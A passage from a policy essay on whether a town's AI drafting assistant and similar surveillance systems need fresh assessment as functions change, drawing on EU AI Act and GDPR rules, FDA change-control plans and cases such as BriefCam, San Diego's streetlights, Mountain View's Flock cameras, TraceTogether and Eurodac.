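In these steps the provider must also consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, the system around the model, other software that someone may integrate the model into, and the computing power available when it runs. A model that answers questions in a test window may be able to do much more once a customer connects it to email and a database.

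The provider must also use strong elicitation, which means making a serious effort to bring out the most the model can do. Its testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must give the model the tools it would have in the expected use, including any integration the provider has planned or considered. If the provider knows that customers already connect similar models to certain software, it must also test its own model with that software unless it can rule out a similar use. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most of these risks.

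The Code is voluntary. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for it in July 2025, and that Meta had said it would not sign. CSET expected regulators to presume that a company following the Code complied with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign must meet the Act's requirements in another way.

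The chapter applies to model providers and places no duties on deployers. Its section on responsibility requires the provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these are roles within the provider. The Code encourages providers to cooperate with licensees and with companies that build on their models, and it mentions agreements to share information, but this does not oblige providers to tell each town what the tests found.

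The town also can't count on being able to read the results. CSET criticises the Code because providers need to publish summaries only when a model may pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to deal with systemic risks. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office.

Even a published report might not contain what the town needs. The provider may have spent weeks testing whether its model could help somebody attack a power station, but the town wants to know whether the assistant can guess from a letter that a resident is ill, and whether a clerk could use it to find everyone who has complained about the mayor. These risks are serious for residents but would not normally count as systemic. The town's own assessment will also miss them if it covers only the drafting of replies. The Code doesn't help a town that buys ordinary traffic cameras either.

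The town could still borrow a method from the provider's report to the AI Office, which must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A deployer could do the same in a few lines. The town's assessor might write that the conclusions about drafting hold only while the assistant has no access to the housing and tax databases and a clerk reads every reply before it goes out.

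## The case for a new assessment each time something is switched on

Suppose the town records that its conclusions about drafting hold only while the assistant has no access to the tax database. On the third view, a manager who later wants to connect the two must wait for a new assessment. The same applies to any other new function, data source or purpose. Washington State's face recognition law already works this way.

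### What the town gains by waiting

When a manager asks for the tax link, the assessor can use facts that nobody could have supplied before the purchase. The details of the plan are now known, and there may be a year of logs showing how often clerks send the assistant's drafts without correcting them.

Waiting can also save work. If a full assessment takes ten days per function, assessing the assistant's eight extra functions would take 80 days. If the town uses only two of them, assessing those two would take 20. The saving is much smaller if the alternative is to spend an hour on each function at the start.

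A new assessment also makes responsibility clearer. The manager who wants the link has to explain why it is necessary and answer for the result. An assessor who guessed at the link three years earlier may have left the town.

But by the time the facts are known, the deployer has often committed to the change. The manager may have promised the council savings and paid somebody to build the connection, so an assessor who finds a serious problem will be under pressure to call it manageable. Assessing changes one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Translation and a memory of earlier conversations might each pass alone, but together they would let the town build a searchable history of what each asylum seeker has told it. A new assessment therefore has to cover the whole system as it would be after the change.

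### Reviews under the GDPR

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires the deployer to review whether its processing still matches the DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. But new high-risk processing needs a DPIA before it starts, so the town can't link the assistant to the tax database and review the risk afterwards.

A change in risk triggers Article 35(11), even if the software stays the same. If residents began writing to the town about their illnesses, the same drafting function would process far more sensitive data. Conversely, a new function, such as a button that makes the text larger, might leave the risk almost unchanged.

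This makes the rule flexible but a little circular, because the town has to judge the new risk before it knows whether it must review it. The GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, whose tasks include monitoring how the DPIA works in practice. The officer can only do that if the clerks and the administrator tell them what has changed.

The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act has a similar trigger. A deployer must update the assessment if the deployer considers that any required element has changed, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026). That judgment is left to the deployer, so one that isn't paying attention may never update the assessment. The Commission published the draft template on 16 November and is taking comments until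 15 January 2027.

### Substantial modification

The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for high-risk systems. Providers must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using the system. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

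Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries this definition on an invented retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion and feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records. It also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be substantial if the first assessment had not anticipated them, but finds smaller changes harder to classify:

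- The retailer starts using the software for all its jobs.
- It retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift accuracy between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings screen.
- The vendor replaces the underlying AI model with a newer version.

Whether the retailer needs a new conformity assessment depends on how widely the provider drew the first one. If it covered all retail jobs and a range of scoring weights, the retailer could make those changes without a new assessment. Schnurr describes the scope as a strategic choice for providers, because it determines who will have to do the work of reassessment later. Even under the third view, then, somebody has to decide at the start which changes to foresee.

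In a new conformity assessment, a provider need not repeat tests on anything the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act. This helps the third view, because the cost of reassessment depends on how much earlier work the assessor can reuse.

The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that, under the Act's transition rules, high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private company with an old system therefore has a reason to describe each update as minor.

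### When a deployer becomes a provider

If the town's drafting assistant is not high-risk, no change to it counts as a substantial modification under the Act. Article 25(1)(c), which can turn a deployer into a provider, covers this gap. It would apply if the town began using the assistant to rank job applicants, even without changing the code.

A provider's duties are much heavier than a deployer's. The town would have to manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess and declare conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, warns that this work is harder once development is complete. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an article by compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), reports that fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual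 revenue.

This puts responsibility on whoever makes the change, as supporters of the third view want. But the town did not build the assistant and may not know how the vendor tested it. The amended Article 25, in force since July 2026, therefore requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to judge compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

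The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. Such an exclusion in the sales documents could leave the town with a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's papers. The exclusion might work as a ban in practice if the town is careful enough to see that it could not complete the assessment, but a careless town might go ahead without noticing that it had become a provider. Schnurr adds that Article 25(4), which requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs, has no matching exemption. It is unclear whether a vendor that excluded high-risk uses would still owe help under that paragraph.

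Deployers can also find it hard to tell ordinary use from high-risk use. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. The HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so the fact that staff do the ranking doesn't settle the question. Data Protection Report advises deployers to adopt a policy, and ideally technical controls, to stop staff from accidentally making the organisation a provider.

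Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the AI Office told EU countries in September 2025 it would cover supply-chain companies' duties separately from the classification of high-risk systems. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both topics among its planned guidance. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the Article 25 guidelines by early December 2026. It still has time before the high-risk duties start, but a town that signs a three-year contract now has to guess how the rules will apply later in the contract.

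### Approving changes in advance

A deployer that needed a new assessment for every update might stop installing updates, including those that fix errors. One solution is to approve some changes before they happen, as Article 43(4) does for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the first assessment and the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, describes such learning as the system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description would cover software that gets better at reading handwriting, but probably not software that starts to read faces.

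The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI software recommends three parts:

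1. a description of each planned change
2. a protocol for making it, including the data, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and all together

For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require that the new version miss no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The company could release the new version under the plan if it passed, but the plan wouldn't cover a version that failed or that also detected tumours. The FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so a plan can authorise improvements but not new purposes.

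The town could use the same method. Its council might approve translation into three languages in advance, provided that a fluent speaker first checks 100 translated letters and finds no serious mistakes. The administrator could then switch it on without another vote. But the council would have to think about translation before anyone used it, which is what supporters of a wider assessment want. For changes that are easy to predict, the two views differ less than they seem to.

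The FDA also has advantages that a town lacks. It can keep a device off the market, and it deals with a manufacturer that controls the software and has the staff to test it. The town would rely on its own administrator to run the test and report a bad result.

Even a well-tested change to one AI system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system was set up for the old scores, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. An assessment of the updated product alone would miss this.

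### Noticing, reporting and refusing

A new assessment can protect residents only if someone notices the change, has a duty to report it, and reports it to a body that can still refuse it. A manager who starts asking the assistant which residents complain most may not think of this as a change.

Schnurr finds that the AI Act does not directly require a deployer or other third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and points out that a company selling a general assistant to many customers may be unable to see what they do with it. The town can write its own rule, such as requiring the administrator to tell the data protection officer before changing any listed setting. That rule would cover the tax link but not image reading, which needs no change of settings.

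A function is also harder to refuse once it is in use. If clerks have used the tax link for six months to answer letters about tax bills, refusing it means slower replies and perhaps more staff. A standing ban on unassessed functions would help where the town can enforce it, because a delayed assessment would then keep the function off.

### A vendor update that nobody asked for

Suppose the update that lets the assistant send messages without a clerk's approval arrives with the function already switched on. The town didn't decide to turn it on, so it had no chance to assess the risk first. The vendor made the change, but it knows nothing about the town's residents and cannot judge how a wrong message would affect them. The GDPR would require the town to review its DPIA, because residents might now receive letters that no clerk has read, but the review would start only after residents were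 exposed to that risk.

The third view can handle this case only if the contract requires the vendor to announce new functions in advance and deliver them switched off. Endal and colleagues list poor communication by vendors among the common problems for businesses that use other companies' AI, so without that requirement a town should not assume it will hear about updates.

Updates that let an assistant plan and act by itself are harder still. If a clerk told it to clear the recruitment inbox, it might rank the applicants as part of the job, even though nobody had decided to use it for hiring. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to such systems, because the provision depends on someone having changed the system's purpose.

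### A setting changed from outside

Suppose a technician at the vendor turns on the assistant's memory while fixing a fault. The software hasn't changed and the clerks see the same screen, but the assistant starts keeping a record of every resident's letters. Police in Mountain View, California, reported a similar problem with a search setting on their number-plate cameras.

A duty to reassess is useless here until someone finds the change. If the vendor makes the settings readable, the town could use a simple program to compare them every night with a saved copy of the approved settings. Residents would then be exposed for about a day, whereas a yearly check by the administrator could leave them exposed for most of a year. The third view depends on this nightly comparison to handle this case.

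### Small changes that add up

Suppose the town treats any update that raises the assistant's error rate by less than 5% as minor. Ten updates that each raised it by 4% would all count as minor, but together they would raise it by 48%. The town can catch this by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

Changes of purpose are harder to add up. Clerks might first ask the assistant to summarise long letters, then to mark the urgent ones, then to note which residents write often, and finally to suggest whose letters can wait. Each request goes only slightly beyond the last, but the assistant ends up helping to decide which residents get the town's attention. Koops's definition of function creep includes this kind of imperceptible change, which a rule requiring a new assessment only after a large step will miss.

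Thresholds based on technical effort have a similar weakness. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission presumes that a company becomes a model's provider if its modification uses at least a third of the computing power used in the original training. Endal and colleagues object that a modification can considerably change a model's behaviour and risks with little computing power. The Commission treats the figure as only indicative and expects few companies to reach it.

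Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether minor updates have together amounted to a substantial modification. Routine updates would generally stay exempt, which would suit Apple and Microsoft, two of the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Schnurr acknowledges that the periodic check would be an extra burden for such companies.

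A periodic check needs a baseline. High-risk systems have their first conformity assessment, but a general assistant usually has none, so the town would have to use its own first assessment. If that assessment described the use only as "drafting replies to residents", it would be a poor baseline. If it also listed the settings, the data connections and the tasks that clerks actually gave the assistant, a reviewer could compare that list with the current one each year and see how much the use had changed.

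## Four surveillance systems that could do more than the public was told

The town and its assistant are invented, but cities and police forces have had the same problem with real products. French police received face recognition in an update they had not asked for. San Diego bought streetlights to save energy, and its police found that they contained useful cameras. In Mountain View, California, hundreds of outside agencies could search number-plate records that the city thought it had restricted. Detroit and Chicago bought live face recognition, but officials in both cities said they did not use it. Journalists and researchers went looking for these cases, so the cases are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

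### BriefCam in France

French police began using BriefCam, a program for searching recorded video, in 2015. It condenses many hours of footage into a few minutes by showing everything that moved, and an investigator can filter the results by clothing, colour or direction of travel. Police had a real need for faster searches. In one case in 2017, the gendarmerie, France's other national police force, had to assign 15 investigators to review video footage for seven days.

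*Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three government inspectorates, found that neither force did a legal review before buying the software. Some officers discovered it at a trade fair and borrowed a copy to try. Investigators thought of it as a super video recorder or a big magnifying glass, so they saw no legal question. Police headquarters asked the interior ministry's lawyers about software of this kind in February 2017 but got no reply. The ministry took eight years to settle which rules applied.

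The vendor added face recognition later, in version 5.3, released in November 2018. It let an investigator load up to 500 photographs and search the video for those faces. The vendor did nothing special to inform its users. The function was on by default, and only an administrator could turn it off. Copies that nobody updated never received it, and some computers lacked the graphics card it needed. By February 2024, 29 of the two forces' licences (43%) included the function.

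It is not certain when the function arrived. In the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), a formal notice from France's data protection authority to the interior ministry, a gendarmerie intelligence unit says the function arrived in a 2022 update that the ministry had not requested. Both dates could be right, because a unit received the function only when it updated its own copy. But Duthe and colleagues list that unit's licence update under June 2023, so it is unclear when the unit could first search for faces.

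The unit also told the CNIL that the function only searched for people of similar appearance, since it accepted even a photograph of someone's back. The CNIL did not accept this. According to the vendor's white paper, the software measures features such as the distance between the eyes and turns them into a code for that face. Earlier versions could already search by appearance and display every face in a video, so the new function may have looked like one more filter. This is close to what Koops means by an imperceptible change.

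On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police had used BriefCam in secret for eight years and were using its face recognition. The ministry ordered the inspectors' inquiry, and the CNIL began its own checks. Both found one use of face recognition, during the riots of summer 2023. Investigators loaded photographs of suspects, some from a police records database, and the software picked out some of these people in street footage. The investigators concluded that the people identified had not taken part in the violence, and arrested none of them. The search was still illegal, because no law or decree authorised face recognition in BriefCam.

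There may have been other searches. Duthe and colleagues counted 563 uses of BriefCam for any purpose. The gendarmerie's 386 uses all date from 2022 and 2023, so its earlier ones are missing. The software deleted its logs after 365 days, and they did not record which functions an investigator had run. The inspectors therefore had to rely on what officers remembered and chose to tell them. One of the three inspectorates, the national police's, held two BriefCam licences itself.

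The inspectors nonetheless called face recognition a "false problem" in a heading of their report. They noted that the forces had not bought the software for this function, that no unit had asked for it, and that people who commit serious crimes often cover their faces. They recommended that police investigators go back to using BriefCam without delay. These are good reasons to think illegal searches were rare. But the CNIL had to decide whether the ministry had obeyed the law, and it found two failures on face recognition. One was the search in 2023. The other was that the ministry had done nothing to prevent users from running the function, and the CNIL ordered it to do so.

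The second finding matters more for the scope of an assessment because it means a deployer can break the law by leaving a forbidden function within reach, even if nobody uses it. A deployer with a duty to keep such functions out of reach can't assess only the approved use. But this duty comes from strict French rules on biometric data, so it would not apply to an ordinary function such as translation.

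The ministry also had no early DPIA. The national police sent one to the CNIL in January 2024, nearly nine years after first using the software. The duty to write one took effect only in June 2019, and the CNIL generally allowed two years to comply, so the police were about two and a half years late.

An assessment of the approved use in 2015 would have missed face recognition. A list of everything BriefCam could do would have missed it too, because the software did not have that function yet. At best, an assessment of all its capabilities might have led the police to demand a say over new functions. It would have worked better for later purchases, such as the three licences that the police inspectorate and the forensic service bought in 2021.

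A new assessment for each change would have had the best chance of catching the face recognition function, provided that somebody read the vendor's update notes. BriefCam has gone through about fifty versions since 2013, but most would have needed only a quick look. Somebody at police headquarters evidently noticed the function, because the director general reminded units in February 2023 not to use any face recognition module. The gendarmerie sent no such reminder, and a gendarmerie unit told the CNIL about the illegal search.

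### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016 San Diego's council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current, a General Electric company, to fit energy-saving lamps to about 8,600 streetlights and sensors to about 4,200 of them. General Electric offered a $30 million loan, which the city could repay over 13 years from its energy savings, according to the local news site Voice of San Diego. City staff presented the sensors as a way to study traffic, pedestrians and the air. The sensors included cameras that stored video for five days.

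The paperwork did mention other uses. In its *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), the San Diego City Attorney's Office pointed out that the ordinance named "public safety" as a use, and that the contract's price list included a service for viewing photos and video. The office compared such services to preinstalled phone apps, which the buyer can use or ignore. Voice of San Diego also found a page in the council's documents that listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" next to "Parking".

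But the hearings lasted only a few minutes, and council members mostly discussed interest and maintenance. One of them, Chris Cate, remembered the surveillance functions coming up at a briefing, where staff assured him that police could not get the raw video. The council had the information, but it is unlikely to have considered a use that staff had ruled out.

In August 2018, detectives looking for video of a fatal shooting noticed a camera in a streetlight. The Los Angeles Times' *As San Diego increases use of streetlamp cameras, ACLU raises surveillance concerns* reports that the camera's footage showed the dead man had attacked the suspect first, and that prosecutors dropped the murder case. The police had not needed to buy or install anything. They had City Hall's permission to use the footage, and they wrote most of the rules themselves, publishing them in March 2019.

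Local reporters brought the police use to wider attention. Cate and another councilman who had voted for the streetlights said they learned of it when Voice of San Diego contacted them. The city held a community meeting about the system in early 2019, more than two years after the vote. Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, conceded that officials could have better informed the public and the council about the change.

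The cameras were useful, though perhaps less so than the city suggested. In the City of San Diego's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (2023), officials credit them with helping to investigate and solve more than 400 crimes, including 56 murders or attempted murders. According to Voice of San Diego, investigators had accessed the cameras at least 392 times by autumn 2020 and had marked the video as not helpful in 29% of cases. The police's new use of the cameras had also begun to spread to vandalism and illegal dumping, although the Los Angeles Times had described a department policy that limited it to violent crimes.

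In the summer of 2020 the council refused to fund the programme. City staff asked Ubicquia, the company that had taken over the technology, to turn everything off. Ubicquia turned off the traffic and environmental sensors, but with the mayor's consent it kept the cameras recording for police detectives for about ten weeks, at no charge.

The mayor ended police access in September, after the council made clear that it wanted a surveillance law first. The cameras kept recording because they shared a power supply with the lamps and had no software switch. In January, the City Attorney's Office had told a council committee that the city could stop storing video immediately by setting the storage time to zero. When staff asked for this in September, Ubicquia refused until the city paid its bill for the previous year. A spokesperson for the mayor said the streetlights could not transmit any data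 (Wray, 2020, *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation*). Police with a warrant could still get footage by downloading it manually, according to KERO's *San Diego police try to sell public on smart streetlights*.

San Diego passed its surveillance ordinance in 2022. A grand jury reported the same year that police use of the streetlights raised no valid privacy concerns. The police then held nine community meetings and answered more than 100 questions and requests from the city's privacy advisory board, which still advised against the plan. After this open debate, the council approved cameras at 500 locations by 7 votes to 2 and number-plate readers by 6 to 3 in August 2023, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*. The new system has fewer cameras than the old one, which had more than 3,000 but could not read plates. The city may also keep the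 new cameras' video for 15 days instead of five.

An assessment of traffic counting alone might have prevented police from using the video, even if it never considered that use. The sensors converted their recordings into anonymous data every five minutes, so an assessor could have asked why the city needed to keep the video for five days. If the city had deleted it within hours, the detectives would have found nothing the next day. A wide assessment would have identified the police use more directly, because the video service was on the price list.

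A new assessment in August 2018 would also have caught the change if officials had treated the police request as a new purpose. But they could have argued that the council had already approved "public safety", which is broad enough to cover almost anything the police do.

### A search setting in Mountain View

In May 2024 Mountain View's council approved a trial of Flock Safety number-plate cameras, which police would use to find cars linked to crimes. California law forbids sharing the data with agencies in other states. Mountain View's own policy also required other Californian agencies to get the police department's approval, which about 75 had.

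Flock's software also had nationwide and statewide search settings. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that the nationwide setting was on from August to November 2024, when only one camera was working. Several federal agencies searched that camera's data in those months, including an Air Force base in Virginia and two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Flock kept no records showing whether they found anything. The statewide setting affected 29 of the city's 30 cameras, and police turned it off on 5 January 2026.

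The Mountain View Voice, a local newspaper, found that more than 250 unapproved California agencies made about 600,000 searches through the statewide setting between December 2024 and December 2025. A statewide search probably covers many cities at once, so most of these searches may have had nothing to do with Mountain View. This is hard to check because the police removed the stated reasons for the searches from the records they released.

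The newspaper had asked for the search records in July 2025. The police had audited the system regularly but mostly checked their own officers' searches. They found the two settings in a deeper audit, which the police chief, Mike Canfield, said was partly a response to the newspaper's request.

The city first said that Flock had turned on the nationwide setting without permission, but it has not been able to prove this. In a later report to the council, quoted in the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026), the police wrote that Flock had never shown them either search tool during setup or training, and that an administrator could turn the tools on or off with a "single click". Flock could not tell them how the settings came on, because the system did not keep logs of setting changes in 2024.

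Lee's *Debate grows over Flock license plate cameras in Alameda County* reports that a critic who has sued over the misuse of number-plate data agrees with Flock's supporters that Mountain View opted in, apparently by mistake. But Santa Cruz's police chief told the council there in November 2025 that a national search tool had inadvertently affected agencies across California, according to a statement quoted in *Flock promises to implement logging feature it claimed existed*, from the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. If several cities had the same problem, the way Flock set up its system is a more likely cause than a mistake by one city, but the evidence doesn't settle it.

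Flock Safety (2026) replied in an email to Californian agencies that customers control their own data and that sharing settings are "fully visible at all times". The company acknowledged that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some Californian communities, and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped. It had disabled nationwide search for all Californian agencies in March 2025. Even if the statewide setting was visible to the Mountain View police for almost 17 months, they were unlikely to look for it, because nobody had told them it existed.

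The police turned off the cameras on 2 February 2026, although Canfield said they had helped to solve crimes. On 24 February the council voted unanimously to end the contract, on which the city had spent $154,650. Flock told the Mountain View Voice that it hoped to work with the city again. FOX 29's *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (2026) reports that in August Flock announced it would make some optional safeguards mandatory for its customers by 1 January.

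The city had already considered the risk of sharing and set strict limits, so an assessment of the approved use could have caught this problem if the assessor had compared the actual settings with the policy before the first camera went live. A wide assessment would have made that easier, because the assessor would have had a list of the product's functions and known which settings to look for.

A rule requiring a new assessment after each change would probably have missed both settings, because they were on from the day the first camera started running. The nightly comparison that might protect the town's assistant would also have missed them if the saved copy contained the wrong settings, so somebody has to check that copy against the written policy first.

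Approved sharing also carried risks. El Cajon's police, who had Mountain View's permission, made about 7,000 searches in the same 13 months. In January 2026, California's attorney general was suing them for allegedly sharing number-plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. An assessor who looked only at hidden settings could have missed the risk from approved sharing.

### Live face recognition in Detroit and Chicago

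In July 2017 Detroit signed a three-year, $1,045,843 contract with DataWorks Plus for face recognition software. *America Under Watch*, a 2019 report by the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, describes the purchase. The city had asked for software that could search at least 100 live video feeds for faces, which the police could compare with 500,000 mug shots. The contract also covered searches with still images and an app for officers' phones.

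The live video would come from Project Green Light, a scheme in which businesses send camera feeds to the police and receive priority when they call for help. By April 2019 it had more than 500 locations, including churches, schools and at least 15 clinics. The Center found no mention of face recognition on the scheme's website or in the agreements that participants signed. The police had no written policy on face recognition until July 2018, when they adopted one that allowed them to connect the technology to any live video, including video from drones and body cameras.

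City officials called the Center's report "completely false and misleading", according to Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network*. James Craig, the police chief, wrote to the researchers that police submitted only still images, and only when they had reasonable suspicion that the person had committed a crime. Craig thus denied that police used live matching, but his account doesn't contradict the Center's evidence that the city had paid for it and that police policy allowed it.

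In September 2019 Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the police, banned face recognition on live video. The ban withdrew the earlier permission, but it doesn't show whether the software can still match faces on live video. The evidence that Detroit never used live matching is mostly statements by city officials.

Chicago disclosed even less. On 10 November 2016 the police department's lawyer told the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois that the department did not use face recognition in real time. On the same day, DataWorks Plus agreed to maintain the real-time software it had supplied for the Chicago police. The company gave the fullest description of that system in its bid for the Detroit contract, where it said that Chicago could choose any of nearly 20,000 cameras to monitor. The city's transit authority and procurement department told the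 Center that they had no relevant records.

The Center concluded that Chicago's system was probably "operational, if not yet in operation", which seems a fair reading. A maintenance agreement is weak evidence that anyone used the software, since organisations often pay to maintain programs they rarely open, but it is better evidence that the police could have started using it quickly.

An assessment limited to still images would have missed live matching in both cities. In Detroit, an assessor who read the 2018 policy might have counted live video as an approved use, but the policy came a year after the purchase. A wide assessment would have found live matching at once, because the product Detroit bought was called "FACE Watch Plus real-time video surveillance".

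A rule requiring a new assessment for each change would not have applied until police connected the first live feed. If they never did, this approach would have required the least work of the three, and a wide assessor would have studied a use that never happened. That work might still have been useful. Summit Medical Center, a women's health clinic, participated in Project Green Light. A clinic deciding whether to send its video to the police would want to know that the police software could identify its patients, even if officers promised not to use it that way.

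### The cases compared

The last three rows of the table give a judgement on whether a competent assessor would have found the extra capability using each kind of assessment.

| | BriefCam in France | San Diego | Mountain View | Detroit and Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Searching recorded video | Saving energy and studying traffic, with "public safety" in the ordinance | Finding cars linked to crimes and sharing data with approved agencies | Searching with still images |
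| Extra capability | Face recognition | Street video for police | Nationwide and statewide searches by other agencies | Live face recognition |
| Who switched it on | The vendor, through an update | Nobody had to; police asked for the video | Unknown | Nobody, according to officials |
| Known use | One illegal search | At least 392 requests by autumn 2020 | About 600,000 statewide searches by unapproved agencies | None |
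| How it came to light | A news investigation | Local news reports | A newspaper's records request and a police audit | Research using public records |
| Assess only the approved use | No | Possibly, by asking why the city kept video for five days | Yes, if someone checked the settings | No, unless the assessor counted Detroit's 2018 policy |
| Assess everything the system could do | Not in 2015, but yes for purchases after November 2018 | Yes | Yes, if someone then checked the settings | Yes, though the use may never have happened |
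| Reassess at each change | Yes, if someone read the update notes | Yes, unless "public safety" already covered it | No, because the settings were on from the first day | Only when police connected a live feed |

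## How often surveillance systems drift from their purpose

The BriefCam and San Diego streetlight cases show that a surveillance system can outgrow its approved use, and there are many others. In some, the police wanted old data for a new purpose. In others, lawmakers added new groups of people, extended a trial or gave more agencies access to the data. Parliaments approved several of these changes after open debate and blocked a few. These cases don't show how likely such drift is, because hardly anyone has counted the systems that stayed within their purpose.

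### Singapore's contact-tracing records

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, a phone app and token that recorded which users had been close to one another. The government promised to use the data only to contain the virus, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). But on 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code allows police to obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The police had already used this power in a murder case.

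The app hadn't changed. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of it, told parliament that he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurances. A speaker for the opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in the government had corrected those assurances for months. An assessor who studied only the software would have missed the problem, because the police power came from a general law. To find it, they would have had to ask who could legally demand the records.

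The government admitted its error and passed a law within a month. The bill let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, kidnapping and rape, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Officials who misused the data could face two years in prison, and agencies had to delete it after the pandemic. Any further extension would have to go back to parliament, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore limits police use of TraceTogether contact-tracing data*.

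The law allowed police wider use than the government had promised, but narrower use than the Code already allowed, so someone counting cases of function creep could classify it as either an example of creep or a limit on it.

The police had requested TraceTogether data only once, to investigate a murder in May 2020, according to Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022). By early 2021, more than 80% of the population had the app or the token.

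### Europe's asylum fingerprints

Eurodac is the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers. If somebody asks for asylum in Germany, officials can check whether they have already done so in Italy, which may then have to handle the claim. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) created the database for this purpose, and it opened in January 2003. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) lists ten purposes for it.

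| | Rules of 2000 | Rules since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Ten purposes, including immigration control, police investigations and statistics |
| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| Main data | Fingerprints, sex and administrative details | Also names, nationalities, facial images and copies of identity documents |
| People who crossed a border irregularly | Storage for two years | Storage for five years |
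| People found staying illegally | Comparison with asylum applicants' prints, then immediate erasure | Storage for five years |

The police gained access between these two sets of rules. In November 2005, less than three years after the database opened, the European Commission suggested letting security authorities search it when they had good reason to suspect that a terrorist or other serious criminal had applied for asylum. It added that the threshold for searching must always be much higher than for a criminal database, because Eurodac holds data on people with no criminal record. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) then set out how the police and Europol, the EU's police agency, could request searches. It replaced the original rules in July 2015.

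At least one change went the other way, shortening the storage period for irregular border crossers' data from the original two years to 18 months under the 2013 rules (Jacob, 2025, *Managing migration through data*). Jacob thinks the latest expansion could help countries identify people faster and trust each other more, but doubts that young children's fingerprints and faces are reliable enough, since both change with age. Jacob also finds the safeguards on sharing data with countries outside the EU limited.

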